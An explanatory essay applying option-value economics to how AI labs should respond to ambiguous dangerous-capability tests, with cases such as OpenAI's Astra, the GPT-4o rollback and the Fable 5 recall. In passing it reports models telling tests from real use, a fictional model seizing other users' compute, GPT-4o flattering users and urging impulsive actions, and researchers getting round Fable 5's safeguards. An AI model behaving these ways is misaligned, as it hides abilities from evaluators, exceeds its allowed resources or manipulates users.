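# Reversibility and early warning signs: how AI labs should act on unclear dangerous-capability tests

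## What does a lab have to decide when a danger test is unclear?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. The results are often unclear, but the company still has to decide what to do. For example, after a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 7 August 2026). OpenAI ranks a model as Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a stated goal. OpenAI had no proof that Astra could do this, but it no longer had grounds for believing that it couldn't.

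The lab could stop work on the model, limit who can use it, tell the public, or carry on. It could reverse some of those steps a week later but not others, and that difference matters a lot when the evidence is this weak.

### What the tests can show

Tests of this kind, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring, and protecting the model from theft. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, places the threshold where access to the model would make someone significantly more able to cause severe harm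 than existing tools do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold needs safeguards before the company deploys it, and a model at the Critical threshold needs them during development too. This made the doubt about Astra a practical problem even though the public could not yet use the model.

No responsible evaluator will run the test that would settle whether a model is dangerous, such as giving an amateur a chatbot and a laboratory to see whether they can make a pathogen. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper and which they expect to correlate with the dangerous ability. The model might answer multiple-choice questions on how to synthesise a pathogen, use software tools to carry out the steps of an attack, or write long answers for a person to score. The most elaborate proxy is the uplift trial, in which evaluators measure how much better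 people do at a hard task with the model's help.

A bad score on a proxy task is useful. A model that doesn't know the steps of a virology protocol can hardly coach a novice through them, so the developer can argue from the failure that the risk is low. A good score takes that argument away and puts very little in its place. Growing a dangerous virus also takes equipment, controlled materials and practised hands, and a quiz measures none of these. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exactly:

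odds of danger after a pass = odds before × P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass | harmless)

If almost every dangerous model would pass the test, and almost every harmless one now passes too, the two groups pass at nearly the same rate, so a pass barely changes the odds that a model is dangerous. A fail would change the odds a lot, but the newest models seldom fail.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, calls this gap a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab (hands-on laboratory) trial. The results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic gave this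 ambiguity as one of its reasons for rewriting its safety policy, so it had some interest in stressing it. Its rivals have also faced unclear results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to models in 2025 because of inconclusive or early-warning results about biological and chemical weapons.

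A model's failure on a danger test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can put a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. A model that fails a task might have solved it if prompted differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites researchers who raised performance on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

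Labs say they "cannot rule out" a capability when a test result is too strong to show that the model is below the threshold but too weak to show that it is above. This use is looser than a strict reading, under which Barnett and Thiergart's point would mean that no lab can ever rule anything out. Some developers also keep a safety buffer so that a model doesn't cross the threshold between tests. They choose a warning score that a model should reach while it is still, say, some months of progress short of the threshold.

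### Ability and harm

A lab with an unclear test result is unsure whether the model has the dangerous capability and how much harm would follow if it does. People often treat these two uncertainties as one.

The thresholds contribute to the confusion. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers mostly use capability as a proxy for risk, while older industries set numerical limits on the risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. A typical capability threshold contains no such figure, and it often leaves out who might misuse the model and what obstacles they would face.

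In biology, a model's high test score may not mean that it makes harm much more likely. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. This is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon with the model's help. Some experts think that novices would still struggle to get the equipment and materials and to carry out the procedures. Uplift studies haven't settled the question. A recent one found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a bioweapon, compared with the internet alone. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that are now out of date. In cybersecurity, it isn't even clear whether a more capable model helps attackers more than defenders, since both can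 use it to find flaws, which defenders can then patch.

Doubts about what a model can do and doubts about how much harm it would cause call for different evidence. Harder benchmarks and better prompting can narrow down what a model can do, as they did for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. But OpenAI could not have learned from tests of the model alone how many capable attackers would try to use it, or how fast the owners of vulnerable systems would fix them. A lab that is mainly unsure about harm can therefore spend weeks on further benchmarks without learning anything that would change its mind.

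### Pausing, restricting, announcing

The lab has three kinds of response, each of which it can take to varying degrees. It can pause training or internal use of the model, restrict access to it, or announce what it has found.

A partial pause can still be expensive, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models the company planned to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. The company was reacting to both the Astra finding and a separate security incident, and it reported that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

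Restrictions are easier to adjust finely. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list ways a developer can cut back a model already in use: block particular users, cap the number of outputs per hour, filter outputs or remove features, forbid high-stakes applications, or shut the model down. They expect developers to combine these according to the threat. For instance, a developer might filter outputs to block dangerous biological designs, or cap their number to slow the mass production of misinformation. A lab can impose the same limits from the first day, or go further and offer restricted access, where only selected, vetted people or organisations can use the model. These measures work only while the developer controls access. Once a lab has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy can run it, and O'Brien and colleagues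 concede that their restrictions become "largely unenforceable".

A lab has to decide whom to tell about an unclear result and how much to disclose. It might brief a government agency, warn its competitors or tell everyone, and it can publish a conclusion without the results behind it. In August OpenAI told the public that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It gave no test scores, but said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. In response to the same unclear signal, it also tightened access to Astra that day with stricter security controls and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet them.

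### What makes a step reversible

How reversible a step is depends on whether the lab can stop what it has started, whether it can undo the effects that have already occurred, and how much money, effort and time each would take. A lab may be able to stop a step without being able to undo its effects. For example, it can take a model offline in an afternoon, but users will still know what they learned from it the day before.

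These questions can be applied to a precaution Anthropic took in May 2025. It put stricter protections around its model Claude Opus 4, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic could stop, since it said that it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Switching off a filter also takes little time or money. The protections were about as reversible as a safety measure gets, but they had one small effect that can't be undone. They occasionally blocked legitimate queries, and nobody can go back and answer a researcher's question on the day it came up, though the researcher may well have found the answer elsewhere.

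Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, with complete irreversibility at one extreme. Two of its three variables, how long the impacts last and what it costs to revoke the decision, match the questions above. The third is substitutability, or whether something else can replace what people have lost. It explains why the blocked researcher with another source is barely worse off. It also suggests asking for whom a step is reversible. Even if a lab can lift a restriction in a minute, the harm may be permanent for a small security firm that built its business on the model and closed while the restriction was in place.

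Keeping a decision correctable also has downsides. In *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, which discusses David Collingridge's work on the control of technology, Croy (1996) attributes them to monitoring, the errors themselves and the time it takes to correct them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models at work with its new system adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

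Collingridge is better known for a dilemma about controlling technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that people know too little early in a technology's life to manage its risks, and that by the time they know more, they have lost much of their control because groups with a stake in the technology have formed. A lab with an unreleased model and an unclear test result is at the early stage. Releasing the model more widely would teach the lab more about its real effects but leave the lab with less control over them.

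### Two ways to be wrong

The lab has to decide whether to pause or restrict a model before it knows whether the model is dangerous. Restricting a harmless model loses research time and customers, and it also hurts people who would have used the model for protection. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. But if the model is dangerous and the lab ignores the warning, the harm is whatever attackers manage to do with it. Bengio and colleagues say governments face the same problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

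With tests of a given quality, a lab that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Better tests would reduce both errors, but a lab facing an unclear result doesn't have them. How much evidence it should require before acting depends on how bad each error would be as well as on how likely the danger is, so a lab can reasonably restrict a model that it thinks is probably harmless.

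The lab may also never find out whether it was right. Suppose a model really has crossed a threshold, the lab restricts it, and no attack follows. The restriction may have worked, or nobody may have been going to attack, in which case the alarm was right about the model's ability but wrong about the harm. These two cases look the same from the outside. A missed danger, by contrast, could be revealed by an attack.

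A lab that misjudges an unclear test may restrict a model needlessly or release a dangerous one, and these mistakes differ in how far they can be reversed. A needless restriction can end when better evidence arrives, though the evidence may never arrive or the lab may not lift the restriction. If the lab has released a dangerous model and the harm has already spread, the same evidence comes too late to prevent that harm.

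## How does the prospect of learning more change a choice that cannot be undone?

In the 1970s, economists studied a similar problem about developing wild land. A government can develop a valley now or wait. It can estimate fairly well what farms there would earn, but it knows much less about what the wild valley is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. The government may learn more later, but it can use that knowledge to make the choice only if it hasn't already developed the valley.

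Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced every unknown value with its average and picked the option with the higher total. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this method overstates the case for developing now, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Averages are the right figures to use if the government has to settle the valley's whole future today. But a government that waits can develop the valley later if the land turns out to be ordinary and protect it if it turns out to be valuable, and the averages leave out this advantage.

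Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the value of learning more before making an irreversible choice, using a partly hypothetical case. A wild perennial relative of corn had been found high in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to create a perennial crop, but only if its habitat survived. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, and a 90% chance that developing it would. On average, the future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and less than $0.8 billion for preservation, yet the chance to learn more before committing was still worth $328 million. A planner who considered only the averages would develop the land at once for any immediate gain over preservation. Given the value of learning more, the planner should do so only if that gain exceeds $328 million.

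### A model that nobody can recall

The same reasoning applies to a lab that has an unclear danger test and is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose there are two periods, and broad release produces a benefit of 10 in each period the model is available. The lab thinks there is a 15% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it would also do 50 of harm in each of those periods. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The lab doesn't discount the future, and it counts harm to other people in full. It will know whether the model is dangerous before the second period begins. The numbers and units are only illustrative.

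If the lab releases now, it expects 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 2.5 in each period, or 5 in all, which is better than the 0 from never releasing. If it waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble with only one period left, so waiting is worth 2.5, half as much as releasing now.

But the lab does expect to learn whether the model is dangerous before it decides in period two. There is an 85% probability that the model is harmless, in which case the lab releases it and earns 10, and a 15% probability that it is dangerous, in which case the lab keeps it back and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, compared with 5 from releasing now. The lab gives up one period of earnings but avoids releasing a dangerous model.

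Fisher and Hanemann use a two-period model that Hanemann had developed earlier, and it shows exactly where the averages go wrong. Here it is with slightly different letters. B₁ is the net benefit in period one, and it depends on whether the lab has released the model (1) or not (0). B₂ is the net benefit in period two, which depends on whether the model is available by then and also on θ, the unknown truth about the danger. E stands for the expected value, or the average weighted by probability. If the lab waits and expects no news, its position is worth

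N(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If it waits and will learn θ before it chooses again, its position is worth

L(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The two formulas differ only in the order of "max" and "E". A lab that expects no news averages each option's value across both possible worlds and then picks the better option, while a lab that expects to learn can pick the better option in each world and then average the results. In the example, N(0) is the larger of 0 and 2.5, while L(0) is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.5.

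L(0) can never be smaller than N(0). Mathematicians know this as a case of Jensen's inequality, but the intuition is simple: a lab that has learned something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. If the lab releases now, by contrast, it has no choice left for the news to improve:

N(1) = L(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Releasing now is worth 5 whether or not the lab learns anything. The prospect of learning can raise the value of waiting but not of releasing now, so it can only push the lab towards waiting. The quasi-option value, L(0) − N(0), is the amount that expecting to learn before choosing adds to the value of keeping the choice open by waiting. Here it is 8.5 − 2.5 = 6.

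Fisher and Hanemann's proof covers all-or-nothing choices. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) extends the result to land that a planner can develop bit by bit, with each extra piece bringing a smaller gain. A planner who expects to learn more develops less in the first period if there is some chance that the news will make them want to undo part of the work. By the same reasoning, a lab that can choose how widely to release a model should start smaller, though not necessarily at zero.

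### The investor's version

Economists who study business investment came to the same problem separately. They noticed that a firm that can build a factory holds something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* popularized the idea.

The simplest case is a widget factory in Pindyck (1990), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. The firm should therefore build under the textbook rule, which is to go ahead with any project that has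 a positive net present value, meaning that its expected returns, discounted to today, exceed its cost.

If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, its expected profit is worth $386 today, even though it misses a year of sales. The $86 difference is the real option value, which is how much more the investment opportunity is worth when the firm can delay than when it must decide now or never. Pindyck writes that a firm that invests "kills" its option and should count the lost value as part of the cost of investing. For the lab, the real option value is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5.

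The option to wait can change the decision a great deal. If the firm must build now or never, Pindyck's figures justify building whenever the probability of a price rise is above 20%. If it can wait a year, it should build today only if that probability is at least 88%.

### Why only bad news counts

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, reduced the investor's problem to a single comparison. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should commit itself if and only if

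cost of delay > probability that committing proves a mistake × size of the mistake

By waiting one period, the lab gives up 2.5, its expected gain in period one net of that period's harm. If it publishes now, there is a 15% chance that the model is dangerous. Once the lab discovered this, undoing the release would be worth 40 to it, because that would prevent 50 of further harm and forgo 10 of further earnings. Waiting therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × 40 = 6, which is more than the 2.5 given up, so the lab should wait.

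Graham-Tomasi describes the right-hand side as a "shadow tax" on acting now. A lab that ignored learning would release the model if it expected any gain in period one. A tax of 6 on early release would lead it to the right choice anyway.

Bernanke's rule doesn't depend on the size of the possible good news. He called this the bad-news principle in a 1983 version of the work. Maoz (2004) explains why in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. An investor who waits for good news earns the same profits after it arrives as one who invested at the start, so those profits don't affect the choice between waiting and investing now.

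To check the cancellation, suppose that a harmless model would earn 100 in period two instead of 10. Releasing now is then worth 81.5 and waiting is worth 85, so waiting is still better by 3.5, as before. But if the harm in period two rises from 50 to 60, waiting is better by 5. These numbers support Bernanke's conclusion that a project's net present value is a poor guide to an irreversible commitment. The lab should hold back a release worth 81.5, but it should go ahead with a model it knows to be harmless even if that model is worth only 2, or 1 per period.

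A lab might argue for releasing now because the model's long-run benefits could be enormous. That argument fails in this set-up, because a lab that waits one period still gets those benefits if the model is harmless. What people lose during the delay does count. If the model was worth 14 in period one instead of 10, the loss from delay would be 6.5, which is more than 6, so the lab should release at once.

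Bernanke's rule describes what an investor should do, and there is some evidence that people act on it. *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* reports an experiment in which students and professional traders behaved broadly in line with the options model, which includes the bad-news principle.

### Two numbers with nearly the same name

The example gives a quasi-option value of 6 and a real option value of 3.5, and economists have disagreed about whether these are the same concept. Fisher, Arrow's co-author from 1974, compared the two models in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) and claimed that they were formally equivalent. If they had been, environmental economists could have used the much larger body of results on investment and financial options.

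The lab's numbers show where the proof breaks. Fisher wrote the real option value as a difference between two maximums: the best that a decision maker can do with learning, minus the best without it. For the lab this is

max{5, 8.5} − max{5, 2.5}

He then removed the terms that both maximums contain, which leaves a quasi-option value of 8.5 − 2.5 = 6. But those terms cancel only if the decision maker makes the same choice with and without learning. Our lab waits if it will learn more and releases now if it won't, so the correct answer is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5.

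Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out flaws in the proof and split the real option value into two parts. These are the quasi-option value, which is the gain from new information, and the pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from acting later when there is no news to wait for. For the lab, the quasi-option value is 6 and postponement alone turns 5 into 2.5, a loss of 2.5, so the real option value is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Fisher conceded in 2005 that the real option value and the quasi-option value are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). They differ even in Dixit and Pindyck's own factory example, which is Pindyck's with every price doubled, where the real option value is $173 and the quasi-option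 value is $227.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) explain in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that whether the two numbers agree depends on what the decision maker would do without the prospect of learning. We can show this with the running example by changing only the probability of danger.

| Probability of danger | Release now | Wait, no learning | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
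|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 15% | 5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 25% | −5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The two calculations give the same answer at 25%, because a lab that expected to learn nothing would never release the model, and both therefore start from a fallback of 0. At 15%, that lab would release at once, so the calculations give different answers.

The 5% row matters most in practice. The quasi-option value there is positive, because an answer would be worth something to a lab that was waiting anyway, but the lab still shouldn't wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the full rule. A decision maker should act now only if the project's net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus what the project would be worth if postponed without learning. That sum is what the lab would get by waiting. At 5% it is 2 + 7.5 = 9.5, less than the net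 present value of 15, so the lab should act now. At 15% it is 6 + 2.5 = 8.5, more than the net present value of 5, so the lab should wait. The real option value doesn't require this addition, because the lab should wait whenever it is positive.

The terminology is still inconsistent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, cites Traeger's work to say that quasi-option value and real option value are distinct, then concludes that economists came to recognise them as the same. It defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better now-or-never choice. By that definition, the lab's quasi-option value would be 3.5, which Dixit and Pindyck would call the real option value.

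Economists also disagree about which number is more useful. The 2015 paper, *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* for short, finds little practical use for the quasi-option value. Traeger agrees that the real option value gives a simpler decision rule, but prefers the quasi-option value because it shows what the decision maker gains by learning and gives up by waiting. For a lab that only wants to know whether to wait, the real option value is the safer number to quote. In the 15% case, it is also the most the lab should pay for a promise that the truth will arrive before period two. The lab would release now and get 5 without the promise, but would wait and get 8.5 with it, a difference of 3.5. If it paid 6 for the promise, it would be left with 2.5, which is less than the 5 it would get by releasing now.

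### The highest acceptable probability of danger

The example also shows how sure of a model's safety the lab should be before it publishes the weights. Call the probability of danger p. If the lab can only release now or never, it should release when

2 × (10 − 50p) > 0

which means when p is below 20%. If it can wait and learn, releasing now has to beat waiting:

2 × (10 − 50p) > 10 × (1 − p)

This holds only when p is below one in nine, or about 11%. The lab's estimate of 15% falls between the two limits, so the lab should publish if this is its only chance, but wait if it can learn more first.

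Two people at the lab could therefore agree about the test results and still disagree about releasing the model, because only one of them expects a better answer later. Neither has to believe that the model is probably dangerous. The one who wants to wait thinks there is an 85% chance that the lab will release it one period later.

The limits depend on the invented numbers, but the pattern is more general. With two periods, and harm much larger than earnings, the prospect of learning roughly halves the acceptable probability of danger. A longer future lowers it further. If the model stayed available for ten periods instead of two, and the lab still learned the truth after the first, the limit for releasing now would fall from 11% to about 2.4%, while the now-or-never limit would stay at 20%. Waiting one period forfeits the same earnings whether the model is available for two periods or ten,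 but over ten periods the published weights of a dangerous model would do harm for much longer.

A lab need not dislike risk to prefer waiting. The lab in the example values every gamble at its average, so it would be indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. It prefers to wait because waiting has the higher average. Bernanke notes that his result holds even for investors who enjoy risk. Pindyck uses a futures market to show the same thing. The firm could fix the price of its widgets in advance, removing all the risk from building now, but building now would still be worth $300 and waiting $386.

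Environmental economists also use "option value" in a third sense, which does depend on attitudes to risk. It is the difference between the most that someone would pay in advance for an uncertain benefit and the average value of that benefit to them, and it can be negative. An argument about timid or bold preferences could be relevant to this kind of option value, but not to the lab's reason for waiting.

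### When the result holds

The case for waiting depends on the release being irreversible. If the lab could fully undo the release without loss, it would lose nothing by releasing now, because it could collect the 2.5 it expects from period one and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. Many of the steps labs actually take are harder to reverse than this but easier to reverse than publishing weights.

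The lab also has to be able to wait. Pindyck gives the example of a market with room for only one firm, where a rival is about to enter. The less time a firm has, and the more each delay costs, the closer it comes to a choice between acting now and never acting.

The information also has to arrive before the lab makes its next choice. If the lab learned the truth only after period two had begun, waiting would be worth 2.5 again and it should release now. Bernanke points out that uncertainty has no effect on an investment decision if nobody expects it to shrink soon. Getting information in time is difficult for AI developers, as Anthropic found with its slow and inconclusive wet-lab trial. The example also assumes that the lab learns the whole truth, but a test that is sometimes wrong is worth less.

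Even prompt and perfect information is worth nothing if it can't change what the lab does. Graham-Tomasi says that if no possible news could show that the original decision was wrong, the prospect of learning shouldn't affect that decision. Suppose the lab has promised its customers a launch in period two and would launch whatever the tests showed. Waiting would then be worth 2.5, however good the tests were. The same would be true if the lab's managers didn't intend to read the results. Waiting is worth the full 8.5 only if the lab is willing to hold the model back when the results are bad.

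Fisher and Hanemann stress another assumption, that what the decision maker learns does not depend on whether it has already acted. This is reasonable for the valley, because people find out whether a wild plant has medical uses by studying it, not by ploughing up the land where it grows. It is also reasonable for a lab that is unsure what its model can do, since the lab can test the model without releasing it. It is less reasonable when the lab is unsure how many people would misuse the model, because release may be the main way to find out. That would weaken the argument for waiting or even reverse it.

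## Which of a lab's actions can be undone, and what remains afterwards?

The lab in the example could only publish its model's weights or wait, but real labs have choices in between. They can delay a training run, limit what their own staff do with a model, let a few vetted partners use it, or open it to everyone while keeping the weights on their own servers.

A lab undoes a cautious step, such as a delay, by carrying on, and undoes a release by withdrawing the model. The five actions below are listed from easiest to hardest to undo.

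| Action | How the lab undoes it | How fast | Who can get in the way | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a training run | Restarts from the last saved copy | Days, if the computers are still free | Other projects now using the computers | Lost time; saved copies that a thief could take |
| Limit internal use | Lifts the limit | Hours | The lab's own security team | Unfinished research; anything the model helped to build earlier |
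| Give vetted partners access | Closes their accounts | Hours | Any partner that holds a copy of the weights | What the partners learned |
| Release to the public through the lab's servers | Withdraws the model or goes back to an older one | Hours to days | Users and businesses that depend on it | What users learned, made or passed on; any stolen weights |
| Publish the weights | Cannot | Never | Everyone with a copy | The whole model |

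The order is a judgement, and the top two rows could easily swap places. It also differs from a ranking by caution, because destroying a model is very cautious but hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues include destruction among the ways to shut a model down, but a lab could then get the model back only by training it again. Training the larger of two models that OpenAI published in 2025 took 2.1 million hours of work by high-end AI chips, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A lab that is unsure about a model should therefore usually store it securely rather than delete it.

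### Why keeping a model internal is not neutral

A lab that has halted a training run can usually resume it from a saved copy of the partly trained model, and it doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree. But OpenAI could not recover the two weeks it lost when it halted some of its training in the summer of 2026, regardless of what it learned during the pause.

Limits on internal use are even easier to lift. Without them, a model that only the lab's staff can use may still cause harm before its release. The example leaves out this harm because it gives a held-back model a value of zero in period one.

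Someone might steal the model while the lab holds it back. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that US officials had already warned of adversaries trying to take leading developers' models. A stolen copy runs without the lab's filters or monitoring, and the lab can't recall it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of theft in period one, and that a stolen copy of a dangerous model would do the full 50 of harm in period two. The value of waiting then falls by 0.15 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.75, from 8.5 to 7.75. The lab should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.75 for security that removes the risk. The risk isn't a reason to release the model, since thieves can also target a model that serves the public.

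Accidents can also happen when a model is used inside the company, especially if staff let it run code and use other systems on its own. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a model takes over other users' requests to get more computing power for its task. The developer's security team shuts it down within a few hours, but only because customers had complained about strange answers. An internal model has fewer users who might notice such a problem.

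The hardest effects to trace come from using the model to build its successors. If it writes some of the next model's training code or produces some of its training data, that code or data remains in use after the lab switches the old model off. To undo this, the lab would have to identify the parts that came from the suspect model and redo them, perhaps including a whole training run. A lab that doubts a model's safety should therefore limit this use early, even if it has no plans to release the model.

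Testing can also add to the danger. To find out what attackers could do with its open-weight model, OpenAI trained internal versions for dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and said it would not release them. The test was sensible, but for a while OpenAI itself held the most dangerous versions of the model.

### Withdrawing a model from users

A lab that gives vetted partners access to a model can end that access by closing a small number of accounts. It knows who the partners are and can check what they did. This works only if they use the model through the lab's servers, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care with partners that hold the weights. Some effects that remain after access ends are welcome, such as fixes for security flaws that partners found with the model's help.

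After a public release, the lab can still cut people off, but there are far more of them and it knows much less about each one. O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user is designing a pathogen with the model, the lab can contain the incident by disabling the account. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, and the lab can only stop other people from doing the same thing.

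A lab must also prepare in advance to withdraw a model well. O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging substitutes for customers in safety-critical work, and writing contracts so that promises of constant service don't push a developer to restore a dangerous model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes these corrections in a wider, layered defence. It adds that they depend on continuous logging and monitoring, and on the developer having already set thresholds for when to act.

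OpenAI reversed a model update fairly quickly in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

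OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to reverse the update. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and people in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI released it anyway, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The reversal was unusually easy because OpenAI had an almost identical older version ready. A lab that withdraws its first model with some new ability has no equivalent to replace it with. The rollback also could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

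### When users resist

OpenAI had much more trouble when it tried to remove GPT-4o completely. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and took the old model away from most users, some of whom protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X during the protest. About 13% described relying on the model, often for work, and about 27% described an emotional bond with it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how common such reliance or attachment was among users in general.

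OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, it gave two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had changed newer models to offer more of the warmth people missed (OpenAI, 2026). The protests continued anyway. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from the protest movement between August 2025 and March 2026, and argues that a technically newer model doesn't necessarily replace the old one for the people who use it.

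GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days when it was finally removed, long enough for people to build habits and businesses around it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that companies might hesitate to withdraw a model once it had become part of other products. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) similarly argues that the opportunity to control a model's behaviour shrinks as users become emotionally attached to it.

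This is only indirect evidence about dangerous models. OpenAI was replacing a product, and users might accept a recall more readily if the company told them the model could help someone attack a power station. But a lab recalling a dangerous model couldn't give two weeks' notice or spend six months improving the replacement.

Users may object to partial restrictions too, so a restriction that a lab can impose quickly may not last long. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could pass sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked, and Wu describes how this became part of the dispute over GPT-4o. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic dropped some hidden limits on the model in June 2026 after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

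### When a government forces a recall

Two days after that report, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 altogether. The company had released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners in defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

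The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. How precisely a lab can recall a model depends on what it knows about its users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved users who could retain access in an emergency, but such a list is useful only if it already records the details that end up deciding who keeps access, such as nationality in this case.

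Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and maintained that the method exposed none of Mythos 5's unusual abilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

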